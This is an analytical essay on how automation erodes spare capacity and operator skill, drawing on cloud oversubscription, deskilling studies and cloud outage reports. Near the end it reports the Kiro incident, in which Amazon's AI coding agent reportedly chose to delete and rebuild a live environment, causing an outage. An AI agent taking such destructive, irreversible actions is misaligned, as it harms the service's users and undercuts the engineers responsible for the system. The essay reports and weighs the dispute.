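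Microsoft's figures are mostly estimates. In *Coach*, Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues (2025) calculate that Azure could host up to 26% more virtual machines by predicting when each one will be busy. They simulated this using two weeks of real usage data because full deployment takes years.

In a test on a real server, one virtual machine used more memory than predicted, and its neighbors slowed by a factor of up to 4.3. Acting on forecasts of the shortage reduced the maximum slowdown to a factor of 1.3. The software ended the first shortage by clearing out unused data. During the second, there was too little unused data to clear, so the software had to add unallocated memory or move a virtual machine to another server. Both remedies need spare capacity somewhere, so they would work less well if every server were as full as this one.

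*Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) describes a method for setting spare power capacity from past use. The method starts from the highest recorded power use for a group of servers, lowers the group's power limit step by step until the servers would have had to slow down more often than the operator accepts, and then adds a 10% buffer. Microsoft's researchers estimated that Azure could use predictions of which work can tolerate a slowdown to fit about 12% more servers into the same power supply, compared with 6% for the earlier method. Microsoft has deployed the controller and the prediction models, but the 12% is an estimate calculated from three months of power readings.

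Typical figures can also hide a local shortage. In *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (2025), the share of time that virtual machines spent waiting for a processor stayed below 5% both on average and at the 95th percentile, but it exceeded 40% on several machines.

### Grids, warehouses and markets

Measured evidence is much scarcer outside cloud computing, and in each of these sectors the reserve works differently.

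Power lines sag when they get hot, so operators limit how much power they carry. The traditional limit is fixed and assumes hot, still weather. Dynamic line ratings use measured or forecast weather instead, so they allow more power on a cool, windy day. They can also show that the fixed limit is too high for the conditions. But under the fixed limit, the unused capacity on windy days was an unrecorded reserve that might have helped after a failure elsewhere. Reported capacity gains don't show how much of that reserve operators now use every day, or how much they had left when something failed.

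If data centers promise to use less power when the grid is short, a utility can connect them without building as much for peak demand. The reduced need for construction is only a forecast until the data centers have cut their use in a real shortage. A company may also count the same reserve twice. Suppose it promises the grid that it will pause data analysis in a heat wave, and also plans to use those machines if one of its regions fails. If the heat causes both a power shortage and a regional failure, the company can't both cut the machines' power use and run the failed region's work on them.

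In logistics, a common formula sets safety stock at *z* × *σ* × √*L*, where *σ* is the typical daily forecast error, *L* is the delivery time in days and *z* depends on how often the company is willing to run out. With an error of 100 units, a nine-day delivery time and *z* = 2, a warehouse holds 600 units of safety stock. An AI forecast that halves the error cuts this to 300, without raising the risk that ordinary changes in demand will exhaust it. But the forecast does not make suppliers more punctual. If customers buy 200 units a day, the safety stock now covers a supplier delay of only a day and a half, down from three days. Walmart's aim of holding less stock does not show that it has cut any.

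In financial markets, spare capacity takes the form of depth, the amount people can buy or sell without moving the price much. Market makers, firms that continuously offer to trade, supply a lot of it. Their software can cancel an offer in a fraction of a second, so depth can disappear without anyone deciding to cut it. To find out whether spare capacity has shrunk, researchers would have to compare depth during shocks of similar size before and after firms adopted this software, because average depth on calm days doesn't show how much would remain in a shock.

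### Capacity held against ignorance

Some spare capacity exists only because people don't know how much they need. *Autopilot* (Findeisen, Świderski and colleagues, 2020) explains that Google's systems may slow or stop a job that exceeds its limit, so cautious engineers request more than the job needs. Across a whole company this wastes a huge amount of capacity, and Google uses software to set the limits instead. Google's month-long trial suggests that better information can free that capacity safely.

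Rasmussen wrote that working close to known boundaries may be safer than demanding excessive margins, which tend to decay unpredictably under pressure. Spare capacity that nobody has measured is a poor reserve because it may be in the wrong place or already gone. The money saved by cutting it can also pay for better protection, as when Uber's program fixed thousands of unsafe dependencies.

This argument is convincing for spare capacity that covers ordinary uncertainty. It is weaker for rare events, because a forecast can be excellent on normal days and contain almost no information about a regional failure or about many forecasts being wrong at once. The same idle server may protect against both kinds of problem, but estimates of its value from a model trained on normal days will include only the protection against ordinary uncertainty.

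The two accounts predict different behavior. If better information drives the cuts, reserves should shrink where forecast errors have fallen and grow again when errors rise. If a clean record drives them, reserves should shrink after quiet periods even where forecasts have not improved. Testing this would take several years of data on reserve levels, forecast errors and routine faults from many sites, some of which adopted automation earlier than others. Few companies publish such data.

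To find out whether a cut was safe, an operator could test whether its current reserve would handle past emergencies, including ones from before the automation was installed. The operator would also have to simulate failures with a shared cause. In the server example, an operator that tested only independent failures would approve a fleet of nine servers.

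## Can operators still take over after long reliance on automation?

Operators' skill is also a reserve for when automation fails. Bainbridge argued that operators would be out of practice by the time they had to take over. Experiments and workplace studies now offer some evidence on how much skill people lose, and how quickly.

### Skill, awareness and trust

A takeover can go wrong because operators' skills have faded, because they have the skills but have lost track of the current situation, or because they trust the automation too much to question it. Gan and Gan (2026) distinguish these cases in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. They cite Endsley and Kiris (1995), whose work on operators left "out of the loop" by automation separates awareness of the current situation from practiced skill.

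| Problem | What happens at takeover | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | The operator understands the situation but responds badly | Brief the operator fully, then switch the automation off |
| Lost awareness | The operator could respond, but must first work out what is going on | Hand over without warning, and compare the result with a briefed handover |
| Over-trust | The operator doesn't step in, or follows wrong advice | Leave the automation on and plant an error in its output |

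These problems need different remedies. The China Airlines captain who missed the growing bank later recovered the plane, so he had clearly not forgotten how to fly, and more practice at hand flying might not have helped him. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which Gan and Gan cite, found that even experts over-trust decision aids and miss problems the aids fail to flag, and that training and instructions have not prevented this.

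### Two weeks under advanced process control

Refineries and chemical plants use advanced process control, software that adjusts many settings together to keep a process running well. People in the industry had long suspected that operators lost skill when they used it. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant companies and vendors, commissioned James Henry of Lamar University in Texas to find out.

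The center's founder, Dave Strobhar, describes the experiment in a Chemical Processing interview, *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023). Henry trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a debutanizer, a distillation column that separates butane and lighter substances from heavier liquids. He then split them into groups that spent different lengths of time with the advanced control on or off. After one week with it on, students had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from 60% to about 30%. Students who had it on for up to six weeks did no worse than that.

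The column was a simulation. For a related study of workload, Emerson (2021) supplied Henry with a simulated debutanizer that ran on industrial control software, so he could trigger upsets that would be too risky in a real plant.

Strobhar gives neither the number of students nor a margin of error, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The students also had only three weeks of training, far less than a plant operator has had, and retention depends partly on initial training. Strobhar expects real operators to do better than students but to show the same pattern, as they have in other studies. It is unclear whether the automation did any harm beyond depriving students of practice. MITRE (2021) describes a 1948 experiment, before modern control rooms existed, in which people's perceptual and motor skills had declined significantly after 7 and 28 days.

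Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) retested people on a complex automated system and did not find the general decline in performance they expected. When faults were complex, however, participants focused more on the main control task, perhaps at the expense of their other duties. If so, a test that scored only the main task would miss part of the loss.

### Pilots

Airline pilots are a better test of long-term reliance, because they have years of experience and the autopilot does much of their routine flying. According to Gan and Gan, simulator tests by Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on automation kept their control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. An earlier review by Arthur and colleagues (1998) also found that unused cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones. Taking over in a control room is mostly diagnosis and decision-making,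 so it probably depends on the skills that fade faster.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. Long experience therefore seems a poor substitute for recent practice. But a comparison between pilots can't show how any one pilot's skill changed, and those who often fly by hand may do so because they are good at it.

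### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced this software. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

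The cause of the drop is less certain because the study had no comparison group of centers that never adopted AI. The season, a change in patients or some other trend could explain it. The Hospitalist reports that after introducing AI, the centers randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. Random assignment kept doctors from choosing which patients to examine unaided, but it didn't make those patients comparable with the ones from three months earlier.

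The drop was larger at centers that started with higher detection rates. The researchers concluded that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but a center with an unusually high rate in one period will tend to have a lower one in the next anyway. They also reported a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", according to HMP Global Learning Network. That could mean that doctors lost skill, or that those who had become used to the software looked less carefully without it.

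A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
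|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance differed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ranges from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. A decline as steep as the Polish one would have taken them to about 21%, so the trial is evidence against a loss that large, but not against a smaller one. The trial also averages results over the whole last phase, in which most of the doctors did dozens or hundreds of examinations. The average would hardly change if they were rusty for the first few and then recovered, but the first few attempts matter most in a takeover.

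Learning with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with the software later performed better examinations, although the study included only six doctors.

In a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, polyp detection without AI kept improving over three years. A letter in response, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that examinations without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those with AI. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate is an imperfect measure of skill, because it counts tiny and large growths equally.

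This evidence suggests that unaided performance can decline after people start using AI, but doesn't always. None of it involves control rooms, where operators may go months rather than days without doing the task themselves.

### Control-room experiments with AI support

AI can also make a takeover easier. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analyzed the results of 87. In two of the three scenarios, an automatic controller failed and participants had to control the pressure or temperature themselves. In the third, the nitrogen supply failed and they had to switch to a backup.

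One group had ordinary alarms. Another had a system that filtered out less important alarms, and a third also had on-screen procedures. The last group had all of this plus an AI tool that detected the fault early, explained what might happen and listed the steps to fix it.

In the two simpler scenarios, participants with the AI tool reacted faster, restored the pressure sooner and performed better overall than those who had only the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. In the hardest scenario, where the reactor was at risk of overheating and many alarms went off, the AI tool made no significant difference to the outcome. Filtering the alarms did reduce errors, but the researchers made 31 comparisons between the groups with and without filtering, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

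Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested 47 participants on a simulated formaldehyde plant in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. AI support improved performance and reduced workload. They report better awareness of the situation in the scenarios they tested, but warn that operators could lose awareness and rely on the tool too much.

The AI worked properly in both experiments, and participants had not spent months depending on it. The results are good evidence that AI can help people take over from simpler automation, but they don't show what happens when the AI itself fails. If AI support is weakest during a flood of alarms, operators will most need their own skills in the emergencies they have had the least chance to practice for.

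### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

In Gan and Gan's model, an organization could end up with unskilled staff without being careless. The organization uses an automated checker and human reviewers to find errors in its work, for example in changes to important software. Practice keeps the reviewers skilled, but it costs money because they have to do by hand some work that the checker could do faster.

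The model adds evidence from three sources: 0.25 units that anyone would have without special training, *K* units from the reviewers' skill and *G* units from the checker. If the organization accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, the share of errors it detects is Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the strength of the evidence into a probability, and 1.645 is the threshold that keeps false alarms at 5%.

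The table applies this formula to two levels of skill. The weaker checker supplies 2.25 units of evidence and the stronger one 16.

| Reviewers' skill | Weaker checker working | Stronger checker working | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (*K* = 0.48) | 53% | 99.3% | 21.5% |
| High (*K* = 5.12) | 86.8% | 99.9% | 75.0% |

High skill raises detection by 34 percentage points alongside the weaker checker, but by less than 1 point alongside the stronger one, because there are hardly any errors left to catch. When the checker is down, high skill raises detection by more than 50 points, whichever checker the organization normally uses. But practice costs money all the time and outages are occasional, so the organization has less reason to pay for practice after upgrading to the stronger checker.

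Gan and Gan simulated an organization that bears the full cost of its errors and foresees the loss of skill. With the weaker checker, the organization keeps all its routine practice and its reviewers settle at a high skill level. It detects 86.8% of errors in normal work and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the stronger checker, it keeps no routine practice and its reviewers settle at a low skill level. It then detects 99.3% of errors in normal work but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. As the reviewers rebuild their skill after the failure, detection recovers to 62.6% after five periods and 71.5% after ten.

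The stronger checker is still better on average. Over a long history that includes outages, the organization misses 8.8% of errors with the stronger checker and 15.0% with the weaker one. During outages, however, it misses 41.3% with the stronger checker and 23.0% with the weaker one. The stronger checker therefore increases fragility while reducing total harm, assuming errors are equally common at all times. If a system change both disables the checker and introduces errors, the average miss rate could be much higher.

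These figures come from invented parameters. The result holds only if reviewers' skill and the checker can substitute for each other, and if reviewers add information while the automation is working. Some tools instead make expert judgment more valuable. If staff matter only when the checker fails, a better checker does not by itself reduce the value of their skill, although one that fails less often would. The model also leaves out operators' loss of awareness and their over-trust in the automation.

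No study has tested the whole chain, in which better automation leads operators to practice less and less practice makes them worse at taking over. Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order, recording how much each team practices, and repeatedly testing the teams without the tool. A separate randomized training program would show whether practice prevents the decline.

### A reserve that lasts until retraining works

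If a company retrains its staff only after the automation has failed, it must rely on their existing skills until the training takes effect, and those skills may still be declining.

Suppose a task needs 1 unit of skill, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. Staff who start with exactly 1 unit will have 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.73 units over the next three periods, so they fall short from the first period. To have enough skill until the training helps, they need to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 units. In general, if a fraction *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to help, the starting reserve must be the required skill divided by *q*^(*L*−1). With a delay of 12 periods, staff would need to start with about 3.2 units.

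In the checking example, detecting 90% of errors without a checker takes 8.31 units of skill, more than even the well-practiced reviewers have. If they lost skill at the same rate over a four-period delay, they would have to start with 11.4 units.

The reserve can be smaller if other training is under way, or if manual work during the outage maintains skills. The formula is based on a steady percentage loss of skill. If skill drops quickly and then levels off, as it did among the Lamar students, longer delays would eventually stop increasing the reserve needed.

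Staff can also compensate by being more cautious. In the simulation, the organization with the strongest checker could raise its detection rate at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6% by accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%. Reviewers would stop or delay far more sound work, but for a short outage this may be less of a burden than maintaining a large reserve of skill.

### Manual running, simulators and minimum shifts

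The most direct way to preserve skill is to switch the automation off from time to time. Some plants have done this for a week at a time. Strobhar called this very expensive training, because the plant loses the money the software would have earned. Skills may also fade between these weeks, since the Lamar students lost half their accuracy within two weeks. Strobhar suggested that an hour per shift might work better, but had no data.

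One week of practice in every 13 would take up 7.7% of the time, similar to the 8.3% taken up by one hour in every 12-hour shift. An hour per shift would give every operator regular practice instead of a burst every three months. Control Global reports that some staff were noticeably worse at running complex processes when their advanced control was offline, but predicts that few managers will make them practice running a complex unit without it.

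Simulators avoid the lost production and can reproduce emergencies that a plant could never stage. Chemical Processing's *Operator Training* describes modern simulators that let operators respond to various upsets and see the effect of each change. In medicine, according to Gan and Gan, a meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues (2011) found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But a simulator contains only the faults its designers put in. Trainees also know that something is about to go wrong, so a good result doesn't show how they would respond after a quiet night. Simulators are therefore a better remedy for lost skill than for lost awareness or over-trust.

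US nuclear regulations set a minimum amount of practice. To keep an active license, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practice specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

The shift requirement alone would be weak protection. An operator could work five shifts in the first week of January and the next five in the last week of June, more than five months later. In a steadily running plant, the operator might also complete all these shifts without handling a serious fault. The annual tests and emergency exercises matter because they make operators practice and demonstrate skills that ordinary shifts may not require.

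US airline pilots must make at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days, but this rule sets no minimum for flying by hand during the rest of a flight. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include more manual flying, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew manually.

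### Processes that nobody can run by hand

Practice at manual control is pointless if the process is too fast or complex for a person to run. Strobhar says that some companies with batch processes, which make products in separate lots, already accept that they can't run them manually if the automation fails. Similarly, Gan and Gan say that an organization may need little or no human reserve for checking if it can safely delay a decision, suspend the service or use a second checker.

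Where stopping is safe, this is a good argument for practicing shutdowns instead of manual control. But Strobhar thinks large continuous processes probably can't shut down every time their advanced control fails. For a power grid, shutting down is the disaster operators are trying to prevent. If many plants use the same software, a fault in it could stop them all at once, so a fallback that is safe for one plant could still cause a serious shortage.

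A safe shutdown also doesn't remove the need for capable staff. It has to work without the failed software. If it doesn't start automatically, someone has to notice the failure and decide to stop, which again depends on awareness and trust.

Some systems have a fallback between full automation and a complete shutdown. Grid operators who could not match the software's second-by-second adjustments might still be able to disconnect some customers and keep the rest supplied. They would need to practice choosing whom to disconnect, keeping the remaining grid stable and restoring power afterwards, because normal shifts give them almost no experience with these tasks.

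## When has cloud automation made an outage worse?

Cloud companies publish unusually detailed accounts of their worst outages, so these are some of the best evidence on what automation does in a failure larger than its designers planned for. In several cases, software spread or prolonged an outage while following its normal rules.

### Metastable failure

A metastable failure is an overload that continues after the event that started it has ended, because the system's response to the overload creates enough extra work to keep the system overloaded. An ordinary overload ends when traffic falls or the broken part comes back. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in a 2021 paper, *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, with examples based on outages at Facebook.

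Automatic retries can make an outage worse. Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second, in the order they arrive. A user's program makes up to three attempts, waiting two seconds for an answer each time. Normally every request succeeds on the first attempt. Then a network fault halts the service for a minute, and requests pile up. When the service resumes, it starts with old requests that have already timed out, so that work is wasted. New requests join the back of the queue and time out too. Every request now fails three times, which triples the load.

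| User requests per second | Load in normal running | Load when every request fails | After the network fault ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30% of capacity | 90% of capacity | The queue clears in about nine minutes |
| 500 | 50% of capacity | 150% of capacity | The queue grows by 500 requests a second |
| 800 | 80% of capacity | 240% of capacity | The queue grows by 1,400 requests a second |

If programs make up to *n* attempts per request, the service can recover on its own only when users' requests take up less than 1/*n* of its capacity, which is a third in this example. Above that level, it is in what Bronson and colleagues call a vulnerable state, in which it works normally until something interrupts it. They point out that companies often run systems in this state on purpose because it is more efficient.

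If a company raises the service's load from 30% to 50%, the service can no longer recover from a one-minute interruption without help. Yet half its capacity is still free, and its response times and error rates haven't changed.

Better automation can prevent the problem. If the programs limit retries to 10% of requests, the service at 80% load receives only 880 requests a second during the failure, and the queue clears. The service would also recover if it discarded requests more than two seconds old.

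For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied gray failures, searched public incident reports. They found 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, and retries helped sustain more than half of them. The team was looking for this kind of failure, so the 22 cases don't show how common it is. However, at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable, which suggests, from a small sample, that the problem is common among the largest outages.

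### AWS, October 2025: two updaters and a deleted plan

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure in the company's Northern Virginia region that lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, to 2:20 p.m. the next day. The failure started in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns names into numerical addresses.

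DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS uses software to update them. A program called the Planner checks which load balancers (machines that spread requests across servers) are available, and writes plans for directing traffic to them. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Each copy runs in a separate group of data centers, so that updates can continue if one fails. That night two of the copies interfered with each other:

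1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force. It then ran into unusual delays and had to keep retrying its updates.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor began applying one of the newest.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It didn't check the plan's age again.
4. The faster Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and removed every numerical address behind DynamoDB's name.
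5. With the active plan gone, the records were in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply a new plan. Engineers had to repair them by hand.

Extra copies of the Enactor protect against a crash, but a slow Enactor did more damage than a crashed one would have, because the others carried on while it could still overwrite their work. This race could not have happened with only one Enactor. AWS doesn't explain what caused the delays.

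Engineers traced the outage to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. The original fault lasted a little over two and a half hours, and its after-effects caused the other 12 hours of disruption.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's numerical addresses disappear |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring DNS, and the system that manages servers overloads |
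| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting that system |
| 5:28 a.m. | The system recovers, but a backlog of network settings remains |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers disable automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed again |
| 1:50 p.m. | Virtual servers launch normally |
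| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers turn automatic failover back on |

### A recovery that overloaded itself

AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines. A management system holds a lease on each machine and has to check in with the machine every few minutes to keep the lease. The checks rely on DynamoDB, so leases ran out during the DNS failure. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but AWS couldn't start new ones on machines without a lease.

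When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the overload continued after the original fault had ended. Engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies. They emptied the queues by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system.

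Suppose such a system can renew 1,000 leases a minute, and an attempt expires after five minutes. It can recover if up to 5,000 machines lose their leases at once. Only a handful of leases lapse on a normal day, so daily records don't show this limit. A region that grows from 4,000 machines to 8,000 would pass it without any visible change in performance.

It is unclear whether growth had done this at AWS, but the company promised to add new tests of this recovery process to its existing large-scale tests. Because the service had been reliable for many years, engineers had little experience of renewing every lease at once.

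### Health checks that removed working equipment

The recovery caused more problems because new virtual servers were starting before their network settings arrived, and the software that checks load balancers put some of them into service anyway. Checks then failed even where the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. The results alternated between healthy and failing, so software kept removing equipment and putting it back.

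All this switching overloaded the health-check system. Its checks ran late, triggering automatic failover that took still more working capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers disabled the failover, the missing capacity returned, and the connection errors stopped. This recovery is strong evidence that the automation was doing harm at that point. AWS turned the failover back on that afternoon and planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove this way.

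Automatic replacement caused trouble in other services. When login credentials expired on machines in Redshift, a data-analysis service, software tried to replace the machines. No new servers were available, so affected groups of machines got stuck partway through the replacement and could not answer queries. AWS did not finish restoring them until 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than 28 hours after the outage began. Failed health checks also led software to shut down machines behind Lambda, which runs small programs for customers, while AWS could not easily start others. These repairs needed spare servers, just as the storage repairs at Azure needed spare disk space.

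AWS's support center failed over to another region as planned, but a component that supplies account information was returning invalid answers, which locked out legitimate customers. Engineers had built a bypass for failed responses from the component, but not for invalid ones. For almost three hours, customers could not open a support case about the outage.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed on November 12, 2026. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the failure as one of nine incidents within six days. The outage began at 16:20 UTC and its impact ended at 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Many other Microsoft services also had problems.

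Connections to Exchange pass through gateway servers. In *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, Constantin (2026) explains that Microsoft had installed a special Windows update on these servers in July. Under heavy load, a defect in the update made tasks queue for the same resource until the server ran out of processor time and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on machines with fewer cores. The update passed those tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

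Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes what triggered the defect. About 15 hours before the outage, software moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the same gateway. The move was routine, but nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of action. When the American working day then brought traffic to its peak, servers began to lock up. Software redirected their traffic to healthy servers, which locked up as well. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

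In a made-up example of how the conditions could combine, 100 gateway servers share 6,000 units of traffic, and the defect makes any server lock up above 75 units.

| Condition | Working servers | Total traffic | Traffic per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 6,000 | 60 |
| 14% of servers out | 86 | 6,000 | 70 |
| Teams adds 10% | 100 | 6,600 | 66 |
| Both together | 86 | 6,600 | 77 |

Either change alone is safe, but together they put every server over the limit. When a server locks up, redirecting its traffic makes the outage worse by adding to the load on the others. Turning away about 2% of requests would have kept each of the 86 servers below 75 units. But Microsoft would have had to know the limit was 75, and its tests had suggested the servers could take more.

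Recovery was slow because restarted servers immediately faced all the waiting traffic and locked up again. Constantin reports that Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for such a broad failure. The usual tools for undoing a change also could not quickly reverse one that was months old, so engineers wrote a new update that restored the earlier code. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC, 15 hours after the outage started. By then it was 2:20 a.m. in New York, long after the American peak. The overload had outlasted the traffic that triggered it, as in a metastable failure, although the defect was also still there.

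Retries did some good here. Mail servers usually keep a message they can't deliver and try again later, with long waits between attempts. Office Watch says that Microsoft allowed extra time for delivery, and Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that all queued business email eventually arrived. Some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days bounced. The retries also left a backlog that, according to Fortune's *Microsoft’s Outlook outage didn’t end when it was fixed* (2026), could take hours to days to clear.

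### How Microsoft's explanation changed

*Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects the company's early statements. In one, the company said that increased traffic was not the cause. In another, it blamed an earlier upgrade to network capacity, which had caused trouble only after a recent network change. The preliminary report of November 15 instead described the July defect, with the added load as part of the trigger. It attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated problem the day before.

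The executive summary of Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, attributes the reduced capacity to "planned maintenance". The two explanations may be compatible, for instance if something went wrong during the maintenance. But a fault would mean Microsoft was unlucky to be short of servers that day, while planned maintenance would mean it chose to go into a weekday peak with less spare capacity.

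Microsoft says that without the defect, the reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and the peak would together have been within normal limits. That may well be true, but the company could have known it only by testing that load on the servers it was actually using.

Earlier outages had also given warning. In January 2026 Microsoft 365 was down for nearly ten hours, and *MO1221364*, a Microsoft notice to customers, gave the preliminary cause as high load while maintenance had reduced capacity in North America. After a four-hour outage in March, Microsoft said in *MO1245624* that it was investigating why its automated recovery had not worked as expected. These outages may have been unrelated to the gateway, but customers had noticed them, so automation had not hidden every sign that low capacity and weak recovery could be a problem.

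Some observers blamed the loss of experienced staff. In an Al Jazeera interview quoted by Tsai, a commentator named Goodwins said that the people who built these systems had left Microsoft and taken their knowledge of the systems with them. This would fit the argument about operators' skills, but the technical obstacles described in the incident reports are enough to explain the delay.

### Kiro and the role of AI agents

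The automation that AWS and Microsoft describe in these two outages was conventional software. According to Tsai, Microsoft said during the November outage that the failure was not related to "AI / agents". The best-known dispute about an AI agent concerns a much smaller incident.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS service had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed human error, saying that someone had set up access controls incorrectly and that any other tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also said that the incident affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in a single region.

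Both accounts can be true. The access controls made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to do it. Amazon is right that tighter controls would have prevented the deletion whoever attempted it, but the agent may still have made a difference. An engineer with the same access might also have deleted the environment, or might have looked for a smaller fix. One incident can't show whether agents are more likely than people to take destructive actions. A company would have to compare how often each does so when given the same task and the same access.

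Amazon's remedies included requiring peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. Review makes sense for agents as well as people, but it reduces some of the speed that companies want from agents. Microsoft's agent skips this kind of check in autonomous mode.

### Accumulation or amplification?

These cases are evidence for two different claims. One is that automation turns small faults into large ones, and the other is that its everyday success hides a problem that builds up over time. The first can be true of a system without the second, as when an otherwise safe service with ample spare capacity has a single bad failover rule.

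| Case | Did a hidden problem build up? | Did automation enlarge the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Azure storage | Yes. Free space ran low while the manager rated servers healthy | Yes. Repairs filled the remaining servers |
| AWS, October 2025 | Unclear. Growth may have pushed lease recovery past its limit | Yes. Clean-up, lease renewal and failover all added to it |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Over about a day, as the gateway lost capacity and gained traffic | Yes. Redirected traffic spread the lockups |
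| Kiro, December 2025 | No evidence of it | Disputed |

There is strong evidence that automation can amplify an outage, but much weaker evidence that it lets hidden faults accumulate, partly because a dormant defect is easy to mistake for a growing one. The fault in Microsoft's July update was no worse in November than on the day it was deployed, and nothing suggests that automatic repairs had been hiding it. The AWS timing flaw was similar. Both were latent defects that caused failures only under certain conditions, and software without self-repair has such defects too.

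The Teams failover most closely matches the four-link chain. Software moved the traffic without most users noticing, which used up some of the gateway's reserve. By Microsoft's account, conditions still looked normal, so nobody had an obvious reason to intervene. Fifteen hours later, peak American traffic exceeded what was left. All four links appear to be present, but they occurred in less than a day. These outages don't show that years of successful automation had led either company to let its reserves decline.

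### Hochstein's conjecture

The software engineer Lorin Hochstein has an explanation for why automation appears in so many of these accounts. In 2017 he conjectured that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either someone trying to fix a minor problem by hand or unexpected behavior from a part meant mainly to improve reliability.

Hochstein (2026) argues in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* that rare changes are more dangerous than frequent ones because people have less practice making them and have built fewer tools to help. This is close to Bainbridge's argument about operators: engineers automate frequent fixes, so the ones they still make by hand are unusual.

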